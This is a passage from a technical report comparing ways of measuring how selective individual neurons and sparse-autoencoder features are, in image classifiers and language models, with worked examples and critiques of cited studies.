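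The index is undefined (0/0) for the dead neuron n4. Morcos and colleagues score dead feature maps as 0, the same score as units such as n2 that respond equally to everything. The average index of n1 to n5 is 0.47 with n4 scored as 0 and 0.58 without n4, so a network with many dead neurons can look unselective even if its other neurons are highly selective.

### The number of classes

The index also depends on how many classes the dataset has. Suppose a unit responds with the same average strength *a* to *k* of *C* classes and not at all to the rest. Its highest class mean is *a*. Of the other *C* − 1 classes, *k* − 1 also have a mean of *a*, so their average is *a*(*k* − 1)/(*C* − 1). Putting these into the formula and cancelling *a* gives:

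index = (*C* − *k*) / (*C* + *k* − 2)

| Classes the unit responds to | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 50 | – | 0.34 | 0.91 |

With the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, a unit like this scores above 0.9 only if it responds to a single class. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it can respond to as many as 53 classes and still score above 0.9. Index values from the two datasets are therefore not comparable.

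The other measures also depend on how finely the labels divide the images. ImageNet has separate classes for school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses. A unit that responded equally to all buses and to nothing else would have an index of 0.996 and a maximum informedness of about 0.998. But its precision would be only about one-third if its top images were spread evenly over the three classes, and it would not be localist for any of them. If the three labels were merged, the unit would have a perfect score on every measure.

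### Rare responses and constant offsets

Chance alone can give a rarely active neuron a high index. Suppose a neuron responds with equal strength to a random 1% of images. With 1,000 classes of 50 images each, at least one class will usually contain four of the images it responds to. The neuron's mean response to that class is then 8% of its full response, while its mean for the rest is about 1%, so the index is 0.78. With 700 images per class, the index would be about 0.4. Shuffling the labels and recalculating the index shows how much of a score comes from chance.

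This makes the index partly a measure of sparsity. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) trained networks with the index as a penalty or a reward, and precision generally rose and fell with the index. But in a network trained on CIFAR-10, the relationship became less consistent when the reward for selectivity was larger. The paper suggests that making activations sparse can maximise the index but not precision.

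A constant added to every activation has the opposite effect. If one class always gives 0.9 and every other class always gives 0.8, a cutoff of 0.85 separates them perfectly, yet the index is only 0.1/1.7 = 0.06. Gale and colleagues constructed a similar example, in which the images that activated a unit most all came from one class. Such an offset is also why the index is 0.78 for n6 but 1 for n3, although both neurons respond most strongly to the same image.

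### Negative activations

The index works properly only if the class means are not negative. They never are after a ReLU, but smooth functions such as GELU can output negative numbers. If the highest mean is 1 and the mean of the other classes is −0.9, the index is 1.9/0.1 = 19, although its maximum is supposed to be 1. If both means are negative, for example −0.01 and −0.17, the index is −0.89.

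Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, measured the selectivity of GELU units with absolute values in the denominator, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero:

(highest class mean − mean of all classes) / (|highest class mean| + |mean of all classes| + 0.000001)

The absolute values keep the score from exceeding 1. For means of 1 and −0.9, it is 1.9/1.9 = 1. But the score is 1, or very nearly 1, for *any* two means with opposite signs, even 0.001 and −0.001, so a unit whose activations stay close to zero could count as fully selective.

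Zhang and colleagues also compare the highest class with the average of all classes, including the highest one, which lowers n1's score from 1 to 0.5. With *C* classes, a unit that responds to only one of them scores (*C* − 1)/(*C* + 1), which is 0.82 for 10 classes and 0.998 for 1,000. The change hardly matters for ImageNet, which they used, but it would matter for CIFAR-10.

Another solution is to divide the difference between two means by the spread of the activations, which is never negative. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) divides by the sum of the two groups' standard deviations and uses values from before the nonlinearity. Adding a constant to every activation doesn't change this score, so n3 and n6 both score 1 for class A. However, the score is undefined for n1, the best detector in the example, because n1 has no spread within either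 group.

Such scores also depend on the comparison group. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which looks for neurons to adjust in a model that processes images and text, defines several scores for the same neurons, including one that compares a target class with a neutral class and another that compares it with the whole dataset. If C were the neutral class in the example, n5 would separate A from C as well as n1 does, even though n5 responds as strongly to B as to A.

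### Measures based on the top images

Precision avoids the problems with averages by using only the strongest activations. In the original version, which Bolei Zhou and colleagues published in 2015, people looked at the 60 images that activated a unit most and said what the images had in common. If 50 of the 60 showed lamps, the precision was 0.83. Zhou and colleagues called a unit an "object detector" if its precision was above 0.75. Gale and colleagues replaced the human judgements with ImageNet's class labels.

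The number of images per class limits this score. If each class has only 50 images, precision over the top 60 can't exceed 0.83, even for a perfect unit. More importantly, the top 60 images can show what a unit's strongest activations have in common, but not how the unit responds to the rest of the class.

Researchers still illustrate what a neuron responds to by showing the inputs that activate it most. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) does this for its examples of individual neurons. The paper found that neurons with close counterparts in independently trained models become more selective as models get larger.

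*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) calculates a "class selectivity index" from the labels of a neuron's top images, giving more weight to images with higher activations. The name is confusing because this index, which also has a maximum of 1, is closer to precision than to the index of Morcos and colleagues.

### The same units in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues compared these measures on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then measured 233 units in the last convolutional layer (conv5), and 2,738 units in the first hidden layer after it (fc6) and 2,239 in the second (fc7). Excluding the misclassified images probably made the units look somewhat more selective than they are.

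In fc7, 1,487 units (66% of those sampled) had an index above 0.9, but only 14 (0.6%) had a precision above 0.9. No unit in any of the three layers was localist. Jeffrey Bowers, one of Gale's co-authors, and colleagues had earlier found localist units for letters and words in small recurrent networks, which process their inputs one after another. Those units appeared when the networks had to remember several words at once.

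The table gives the units with the highest index and the highest precision in each layer. Precision here uses the top 100 images.

| Unit | Index | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| fc7, highest index | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| fc7, highest precision | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| fc6, highest index | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| fc6, highest precision | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| conv5, highest index | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| conv5, highest precision | 0.55 | 0.77 |

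Two units in fc6 had almost the same index but precisions of 0.01 and 0.95. Across units, the correlation between index and precision was 0.38, and the correlations involving maximum informedness were 0.10 to 0.15.

The number of classes explains much of this. Gale and colleagues also calculated each unit's index for its second-best class. In fc7, the average was 0.848 for the best class and 0.831 for the second-best, so most units were not selective for a single class. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but its highest precision was 0.14, for orangutans.

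The fc6 unit with the highest precision responds to Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 are Monarchs, a precision of 0.98. But the dataset contains 1,241 correctly classified Monarchs, so those 59 are only 5% of them. Another 72 Monarchs don't activate the unit at all. The highest recall at perfect precision in the comparison was 0.08, for an fc7 unit that also responds to Monarchs. At least one image of another class activated that fc7 unit more strongly than 92% of the Monarchs did.

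The fc6 unit is also silent for about 83% of all images, which brings its mean activation for the other classes close to zero and helps explain its index of 0.92.

### People's judgements of generated images

Gale and colleagues also tested activation maximisation, a method that generates images designed to activate a unit strongly. For each unit, they showed volunteers a panel of 100 generated images and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. Five or six people saw each panel. The last two columns cover only units for which at least 80% of viewers said yes.

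| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | People's label matched the class of the most activating photograph | People's label matched the class with the highest index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 22% | 4% | 34% | 0% |
| fc6 | 21% | 3% | 23% | 19% |
| Output | 71% | 59% | 95% | 95% |

The output layer is a useful check because training assigns each of its units to one class. All the methods agree there, but not in the hidden layers. For one conv5 unit, people saw dogs and the most activating photograph was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest index was "monitor". The 0% for conv5 is based on only about 11 units, so it is imprecise.

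A recognisable generated image is also weak evidence of how a unit responds to ordinary photographs, because it depends, like precision, on the most extreme activations.

### False alarms and rare classes

Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors, partly because of very high "false alarm" rates. The unit with the highest maximum informedness scored 0.91, again for Monarchs, and they report that its false alarm rate was above 99% at its best cutoff.

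These two figures cannot both be right under the stated definition of the false alarm rate, which is the share of *other* images above the cutoff. That share is 1 minus the specificity, so informedness equals recall minus the false alarm rate. Since recall can't exceed 100%, an informedness of 0.91 means the false alarm rate is at most 9%.

Their explanation of the figure describes a different quantity, the share of images *above the cutoff* that are not Monarchs. This share can be very high even for a good unit because Monarchs are so rare in the dataset. The table uses an assumed recall of 95% and false alarm rate of 4%, which give an informedness of 0.91.

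| | Actual dataset | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 1,241 | 1,241 |
| Other images | 720,295 | 1,241 |
| Monarchs above the cutoff (95%) | 1,179 | 1,179 |
| Other images above the cutoff (4%) | 28,812 | 50 |
| Share above the cutoff that are not Monarchs | 96% | 4% |

The same unit with the same cutoff is wrong 96% of the time in one dataset and 4% of the time in the other. Even on this reading, the reported figure of "over 99%" seems slightly too high, because the share peaks at about 98%, when recall is 100% and the false alarm rate is 9%.

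Gale and colleagues are still right that nobody could use this unit alone to find Monarchs in ImageNet. At 95% recall, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.16% for half the images above the cutoff to be Monarchs. But later layers can combine this unit's output with evidence from other units, and this unit provides a lot of evidence. In the table, being above the cutoff raises the chance that an image is a Monarch from 1 in 581 to 1 in 25.

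### Network Dissection

Class labels can't identify units that respond to wheels, stripes or the colour red. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared units with 1,197 visual concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Their images have pixel-level labels for every type of concept except scenes and textures, which are labelled for the whole image.

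For each convolutional unit, the method finds the cutoff that only 0.5% of its activations exceed across all positions in all images. It enlarges the unit's feature map to the size of the image and marks the area above the cutoff. The score is the overlap between this area and the concept's area, divided by the total area the two cover together. If the marked area is 100 pixels, buses cover 400 and 50 pixels are in both, the score is 50/(100 + 400 − 50) = 0.11. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its score is above 0.04.

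The fixed share of 0.5% limits how high a score can be. If a unit marks 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 20%, the score can't exceed 0.5/20 = 0.025, even if every marked pixel belongs to the concept. A concept that covers 0.01% of the pixels can't score above 0.02. Units for very common or very rare concepts could therefore fail to qualify however selective they are. These limits are approximate because the method leaves out images with no labels from the concept's category. A later version, in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), marks the top 1% instead and uses another network to label the pixels. Its examples include an airplane detector that scores 0.09.

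*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the 0.04 cutoff is surprisingly low and that Bau and colleagues don't explain it. It adds that only a small fraction of units exceed the cutoff, even in the network with the most interpretable units. Bau and colleagues say that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The stable ranking supports using the method to compare networks, but it doesn't justify calling a particular unit a "bus detector".

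Gale and colleagues used 300 images of buses and 99,700 other images to test units that the method had labelled as bus detectors. The table shows four of these units, from the networks VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Places365 is a collection of photographs of scenes.

| Network (training data) | Overlap | Mean for buses | Mean for other images | Index | Precision, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (Places365) | 0.15 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
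| GoogLeNet (Places365) | 0.17 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.11 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.08 | 125.7 | 22.0 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

All four units respond more strongly to buses on average, but the third has no buses among its top 100 images. The fourth has a lower overlap score and the highest precision. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Network Dissection, because its labels come from different photographs and it measures where in an image a unit is active.

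An experiment by Bau and colleagues bears on whether accuracy requires selectivity, because it shows that two networks can have identical accuracy and very different numbers of selective units. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces each unit's activation with a weighted mixture of all 256. Reversing the rotation before the next layer leaves the network's answers unchanged, but the number of different concepts detected by at least one unit fell by 80% in the rotated layer.

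### Testing the measures with wrong labels

A good measure should give a neuron a lower score when someone replaces its correct label with a worse one. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures this way on vision and language models in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. In one test they removed the label from a random half of the inputs that had it, making the concept too narrow. In the other they added the label to random inputs until twice as many had it, making the concept too broad. The table gives the share of neurons whose score fell noticeably.

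| Measure | Concept too narrow | Concept too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 0% |
| Recall | 46% | 100% |
| Difference between mean activations | 60% | 99% |
| Overlap (IoU) | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation with the label | 99% | 100% |

Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall", so the table uses this report's definitions instead. Precision fails the second test because adding labels to images outside a unit's top images can't lower it. For a unit that responds only to dogs, the label "animal" has the same precision as "dog".

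Most of the failures involve rare concepts. When a concept applies to a tiny share of inputs, adding or removing a few labels barely changes an average over all the other inputs. In a second comparison, on neurons whose correct labels were known, correlation was best at scoring correct labels above wrong ones.

The class selectivity index was not among the 18, but the same tests are easy to apply to an ideal neuron that outputs 1 for every Monarch and 0 for everything else. Removing half the labels leaves the mean for labelled images at 1 and raises the mean for the others to about 0.0009, so the index falls only from 1 to 0.998. Doubling the labels lowers the mean for labelled images to 0.5, but the mean for the others stays at 0, so the index remains 1. For the same reason, n3 scores 1 even though it responds to only half of class A.

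### Choosing a measure

The best measure depends on the question.

| Purpose | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing ReLU networks on the same dataset, or training them to be more or less selective | Index | It needs only class means and changes smoothly with the activations |
| Describing what a unit's strongest activations have in common | Precision | It depends on nothing else |
| Claiming that one unit represents a class by itself | Localist selectivity or recall at perfect precision | A single stronger activation from another class counts against the unit |
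| Finding out how well one cutoff separates a class from the rest | Maximum informedness | It doesn't depend on how rare the class is |
| Measuring everything a unit's activation reveals about class | Mutual information | It includes information from silence and about groups of classes |
| Finding units for parts, textures or colours | Network Dissection | It uses labels for regions of an image |
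| Checking whether a label fits a unit's whole range of activations | Correlation | It falls when the label is too broad or too narrow |

Measures that use every activation are better suited than precision to explaining a network's accuracy, because later layers receive a unit's output for every image, not only for the 60 that activate it most. But no measure in the table accounts for what later layers do with that output, so the network might hardly use a highly selective unit.

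## Selectivity in language models, where there are no class labels

An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, but a language model learns to predict the next token. Treating each token as a class would make the class selectivity index almost useless. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and a neuron that responded equally to 1,000 of them and to no others would still have an index of 0.98.

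Researchers therefore label the text themselves, for example by language, topic, the part of speech of each word, or whether a sentence contains a concept such as "earthquake". Some describe a neuron by the individual tokens it fires on. *Darkness Visible* (2026) lists one that fires on "and", "but" and "also" in the middle of a clause but not at clause boundaries. It fires on 88% of tokens, so the tokens where it doesn't fire are more informative.

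A single word can be French, a noun and the name of a food, so a neuron's selectivity depends on which set of labels we use. A neuron that scores high on one set may score even higher on another that nobody has tried.

### Firing rates across languages

Language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, measures how unevenly a neuron fires across languages. Tang and colleagues introduced it in 2024. For each language *k*, one measures *r*ₖ, the share of tokens for which the neuron's activation is above zero. Dividing each rate by the sum of the rates gives shares *q*ₖ that add up to 1. Then:

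LAPE = −Σ *q*ₖ ln *q*ₖ

A low score means the neuron fires mainly for one or a few languages. The maximum is the logarithm of the number of languages, which is 1.39 for four languages. Here are four invented neurons.

| Neuron | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0.71 |
| B | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.71 |
| C | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.10 |
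| D | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.39 |

Neurons A and B have the same score, although B hardly ever fires. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore requires a minimum firing rate, as Tang and colleagues did. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), the original method set this minimum at the 95th percentile of all firing rates and kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which compares programming languages, reports minimums of 0.53 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B, so a "language-specific" neuron in these models has to fire on more than half the tokens of at least one language. Keeping a fixed percentage of neurons also means that researchers largely choose how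 many language neurons they find.

Neuron C identifies English perfectly because it is inactive only on English, but its score is closer to the maximum than to neuron A's. Neuron D has the worst possible score even if its activation is always 5 for English and 1 for everything else, because LAPE does not measure the size of activations.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested whether LAPE finds neurons for languages or for scripts. They transliterated sentences from Hindi, Chinese and other languages into the Latin alphabet and selected neurons again. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the original and new sets (neurons in both, divided by neurons in either) was typically below 0.3. Overlap with the English neurons was near zero. Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect, with overlaps often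 above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, so noise in the selection doesn't fully explain the low overlap after transliteration. The "Hindi" neurons seem to respond mainly to how Hindi is written. But changing the script also changes almost every token, while shuffling keeps most of them, so the neurons might be responding to particular tokens rather than to the script.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaces firing rates with the full distribution of activations. If *p* and *q* are a neuron's distributions for two languages, their overlap is:

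overlap = ∫ min(*p*(*v*), *q*(*v*)) d*v*

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no values in common, so it would single out English for both C and D. The method selects neurons whose distributions for one language, or a small group of languages, overlap little with those for all the others.

The researchers compared the two metrics on seven languages by replacing each selected neuron's activation with its average over the other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the neurons selected by the new metric raised the intended language's loss on Wikipedia text 4.9 times as much per neuron as replacing LAPE's did. Replacing LAPE's 61 English neurons had no measurable effect on English, whereas replacing the new metric's English neurons raised the loss by 1.47. Randomly chosen neurons, shifted by the same amount relative to their usual variation, had about 1%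 of the effect.

Between 63% and 72% of the new English neurons had a negative average activation on English text, so counting positive activations would miss them. Such small negative gate values can still matter, as in the earlier example of a gated layer. LAPE did even worse when the researchers selected neurons by the product of the gate and the up-projection. That product is positive about half the time in every language, so almost every neuron scores near the maximum.

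Few of the new neurons were selective for Chinese alone. Most of those that responded distinctively to Chinese also responded distinctively to Japanese or another language, and altering the Chinese–Japanese group raised the loss by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese. The labels can be finer than the categories a neuron responds to, as with ImageNet's separate classes for different kinds of bus.

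*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) selected neurons in 17 models by another criterion, activation multiplied by gradient. Ablating the neurons selected for English did significantly more harm to English in only five of the models. The paper concludes that most models have some language-specific structure, but that which language is found, and how cleanly, depends on how one measures a neuron's importance.

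### Average precision

For concepts, researchers often treat each neuron as a detector. They collect sentences that contain the concept (positives) and sentences that don't (negatives), and rank them by the neuron's activation. If there are *P* positives and the *i*-th of them is at position *rank*ᵢ, then:

average precision = (1/*P*) Σ *i* / *rank*ᵢ

Average precision takes the precision among all sentences down to each positive one in the ranking, then averages these values, so it covers many cutoffs instead of only the top 60 or 100. If two of six sentences mention cats and they rank first and third for a neuron, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.

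As with the false alarms for Monarch butterflies, the score depends on how rare the positives are. If each negative sentence in the example had nine near-copies with the same activation, the second cat sentence would fall to twelfth place and the score would drop to (1/1 + 2/12)/2 = 0.58. A neuron that ranks sentences at random gets a score roughly equal to the fraction of sentences that are positive.

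*Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) used 400 positive and 1,000 negative sentences per concept and called neurons that scored above a threshold "experts". It tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 and describes 0.5 as the line between positive and negative association. With these sentence counts, the chance level is about 0.29, so a neuron scoring 0.4 would also be positively associated with the concept.

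They then tested whether concepts that people consider similar share experts. At the 0.5 threshold, the correlation between shared experts and human similarity ratings was 0.70 for the Pythia model with 70 million parameters, 0.77 for the one with 1 billion and 0.79 for the one with 12 billion. Agreement between people was 0.84. Comparing the models' final-layer vectors for single words gave a correlation of at most 0.25. In a pilot study on GPT-2, the experts found with different samples of sentences overlapped by about 0.8. These results suggest that the metric captures some aspect of meaning, though sentences about cats and dogs also share many words, which could account for some of the shared experts.

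Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, used average precision to follow 200 concepts through the training of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. By the end, about a sixth of the 500 best neurons for a concept in one language were also among the 500 best in another, compared with less than 1% expected by chance. They also set the neurons for a concept in Spanish to their typical values for that concept and let the model write freely. Setting the "earthquake" neurons this way produced text about earthquakes in Spanish at step 10,000, but in English by step 400,000. The sentences in each language were translations of the same English ones, so shared details such as names might have increased the overlap.

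Selecting neurons by rank can count weakly selective neurons as selective. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, ranked neurons in Llama-3-8B by average precision on 60 questionnaire items covering five personality traits. They then forced the top 30% of neurons in a layer or the whole model to extreme values. This changed a linear classifier's prediction of the trait to the intended one over 80% of the time for some traits, but changed the model's own answer at most about half the time. Such a large group must include many weakly selective neurons, and with only 60 items, some neurons will rank highly by chance.

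### The same neuron on different datasets

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how misleading a neuron's most activating texts can be. They studied the final layer of BERT, an early transformer. Neuron 221 responded most strongly to these sentences:

| Dataset | Sentences that activated neuron 221 most |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
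| Wikipedia passages | Historical events, beginning with a date |
| Novels | People taking an object out of a pocket, coat or case |

Bolukbasi and colleagues checked 25 random neurons by showing annotators sets of ten sentences, each set from one of four datasets. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets containing the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Someone with only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern and probably stopped there.

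They suggest two main causes. First, each dataset covers only a small part of the language, and a simple classifier could tell from BERT's activations which dataset a sentence came from. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the extreme of any direction tend to resemble each other. When the two annotators looked at random mixtures of neurons instead of single neurons, both found a pattern 82% of the time. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents a concept.

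Even on one dataset, a feature's weaker activations can have a different meaning from its strongest ones. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of a learned feature that activated most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on text about international conflict in general.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, examined the full range of activations. For news articles in Llama-3.2-3B, a neuron's activations for each topic formed a roughly bell-shaped curve, and in the most strongly responding neurons the curves for different topics overlapped little. In one neuron, articles about computer chips produced activations near the average for science and technology, while articles that mixed technology with business, such as one about Wi-Fi subscription plans, produced activations near the top of that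 range. Looking only at the top activations would therefore have given the wrong idea of what was typical. Changing activations only within the range for one concept did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than disabling the whole neuron.

Haider and colleagues also compared the top 30% of neurons in GPT-2 for positive film reviews with the top 30% for negative ones, and found that the two groups shared over 60% of their neurons. They take this as a sign that neurons encode several concepts. The overlap is weak evidence for that, because a neuron that responds to film reviews in general would be in both groups.

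### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, where a feature is a property of the input, such as being in French. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours and two neurons. Red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87), so the three directions are 120° apart. Each colour's readout is the dot product of the activations with its direction, with negative values set to zero. If only green is present, green reads 1 and the others read 0. If red and green are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), so red and green each read 0.5 and blue reads 0. If all three are present, the activations cancel to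 (0, 0) and every colour reads 0. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. If two neurons have activations (1, 0) on one input and (0, 1) on another, rotating the activations by 45° gives both neurons nonzero activations on both inputs, even though there are still only two features for two neurons.

| | Original | Rotated |
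|---|---|---|
| First input | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Second input | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Share of zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Hoyer score of each input | 1 | 0 |
| Class selectivity index of the second neuron | 1 | 0 |

The Hoyer score falls from its maximum to its minimum, and the second neuron now responds equally to both inputs. A linear readout, such as the weighted sum at the start of the next layer, can still access all the same information. With weights of 0.71 and 0.71, it gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the first input and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 for the second, the same values the first neuron gave before. Sparsity and selectivity therefore depend on the choice of axes, even when the information is the same.

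There is no superposition here, because two features at right angles fit in two dimensions. Both *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) list rotation as another source of polysemantic neurons. The former adds that polysemantic neurons appear even in networks with spare capacity. Superposition doesn't depend on the choice of axes, since the three colours stay 120° apart under any rotation.

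A network's own axes can still be special because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating its inputs generally changes what the layer computes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden neurons of Llama 3.1 8B's feedforward layers with the entries of those layers' output vectors, which have no nonlinearity of their own. For each, they looked for the smallest set that could make a verb agree with its subject while the rest were held at their averages. The sets of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller. With a better method for scoring importance, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results, roughly as few as with the learned features described below. The test sentences followed simple templates, so other tasks may need many more neurons.

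The BERT "neurons" were also entries of an output vector, which may partly explain why random mixtures of them seemed just as meaningful. The result might not hold for hidden neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders and their L0

If features don't line up with neurons, one can try to learn better axes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns a model's activations *x* into a longer list of feature activations *f*, most of them zero, and then reconstructs *x*:

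*f* = *σ*(*W*e(*x* − *b*d) + *b*e), reconstruction = *W*d*f* + *b*d

*W*e and *W*d are weight matrices, *b*e and *b*d are biases, and *σ* is ReLU or a variant of it. LAPE and average precision work on these features just as they do on neurons. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an autoencoder's reconstruction task cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together.

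An autoencoder's L0 is the average number of features active per token. With 32,768 features and an L0 of 200, 99.4% of feature activations are zero and the average feature fires on 0.6% of tokens. Both figures reflect the researcher's choice of L0, not a property of the language model. Researchers set L0 directly in TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders and adjust it in others through a penalty on active features. They can train autoencoders with an L0 of 10 or 2,000 on the same layer.

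Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there are right and wrong values of L0, which researchers have usually treated as a free choice between sparser features and better reconstruction. They built artificial data from 50 known features. They say 11 were active on average, although the probabilities they give add up to 9.9. They trained autoencoders on this data with three values of L0.

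| L0 | Learned features |
|---|---|
| 5 | All mixed with other features |
| 11 | All correct |
| 18 | Many correct, others mixed |

An autoencoder with too few active features can reconstruct more of its input by blending features that tend to occur together. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while one that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Choosing the autoencoder with the lower error at a given L0 would therefore mean rejecting the correct features. The autoencoder also mixes features that normally occur apart, by subtracting one from the other. Raising L0 to 11 later in training didn't fully correct an autoencoder that had started with too low an L0, but lowering it from 20 worked.

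For real language models, nobody knows the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead used over 100 tasks that test how well a few learned features can detect a labelled property. In the layers they tested of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, performance peaked at an L0 of around 200. Many publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so their features may be blends of the true ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also propose a check that needs no labels, which is to measure the average similarity between the directions of different features. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the correct L0. In Gemma, it was almost flat over a wide range of L0, so the check is better at ruling out very low L0 values than at finding the best one.

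*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also found that an autoencoder can reconstruct its data well and still learn the wrong features. It trained four types of autoencoder on artificial data from *SynthSAEBench* (2026). Raising the number of active features from 20 to 100 improved the match with the true features for all four, but the match for one type, JumpReLU, was still only 0.50 out of 1, even though it reproduced 89% of the variation in the data.

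A single L0 may not suit every input either. *SoftSAE* (2026) lets the number of active features vary from input to input, and found that images with one object on a plain background needed only a few.

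## What theory says about sparsity and generalisation

Theorists have proposed two main reasons why sparse networks might do well on new data. One is that a network that uses few neurons for each input is effectively smaller, so it has less capacity to memorise its training data. The other is that whatever makes training go well also switches neurons off, which would make sparsity a by-product. Theorems support both explanations, but the theorems define sparsity in different ways, and few use the share of zeros that experimenters usually report.

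### The smaller network around each input

A ReLU neuron that outputs zero has no effect on the network's answer. In a digit classifier with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, an image that activates 20 hidden neurons uses only 15,880 of the 79,400 weights. Very similar images usually activate the same 20 neurons, so near that image the network behaves like one with only 20 hidden neurons. The reduction is larger between two hidden layers, where only 4% of the connecting weights matter if 20% of the neurons in each layer are active.

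But other images activate other neurons, so the network as a whole can still use all its weights. In the extreme case, a network could have a separate neuron for each of 1,000 training images. Its activations would be 99.9% sparse, and it would have memorised the training set.

Muthukumar and Sulam (2023), in *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks*, therefore add two requirements: the zeros must survive small changes to the weights, and training must not have moved the weights too far. Suppose five neurons have totals of 3, −0.01, −2, −4 and −5 before the ReLU. The share of zeros is 80%. If small weight changes can shift each total by 0.1, the second neuron might switch on, so only 60% are stable zeros. Their bound is roughly:

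error on new data ≤ *E* + 2*KU* + √(*D*/*m*)

| Symbol | Meaning | If one requires more stable zeros |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | share of training examples that the network gets wrong, or gets right by too small a margin | falls |
| *U* | share of training examples for which some layer has too few stable zeros | rises |
| *D* | squared distance between the trained weights and some reference weights, divided by the size of the weight changes the network must tolerate | falls |
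| *K*, *m* | number of hidden layers, number of training examples | unchanged |

The bound holds with high probability for fully connected ReLU networks without biases, as long as the reference weights don't depend on the examples used to compute the bound. It is only an upper limit, so a sparser network with a smaller bound could still make more errors than a denser one.

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is useless. With 12 hidden layers, the bound exceeds 1 once about 4% of training examples have too few stable zeros, because *U* is multiplied by 24. Muthukumar and Sulam tested much smaller networks on handwritten digits. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the bound was below 1 when the reference weights came from training on a separate 5% of the data, and close to 1 when they were all zero.

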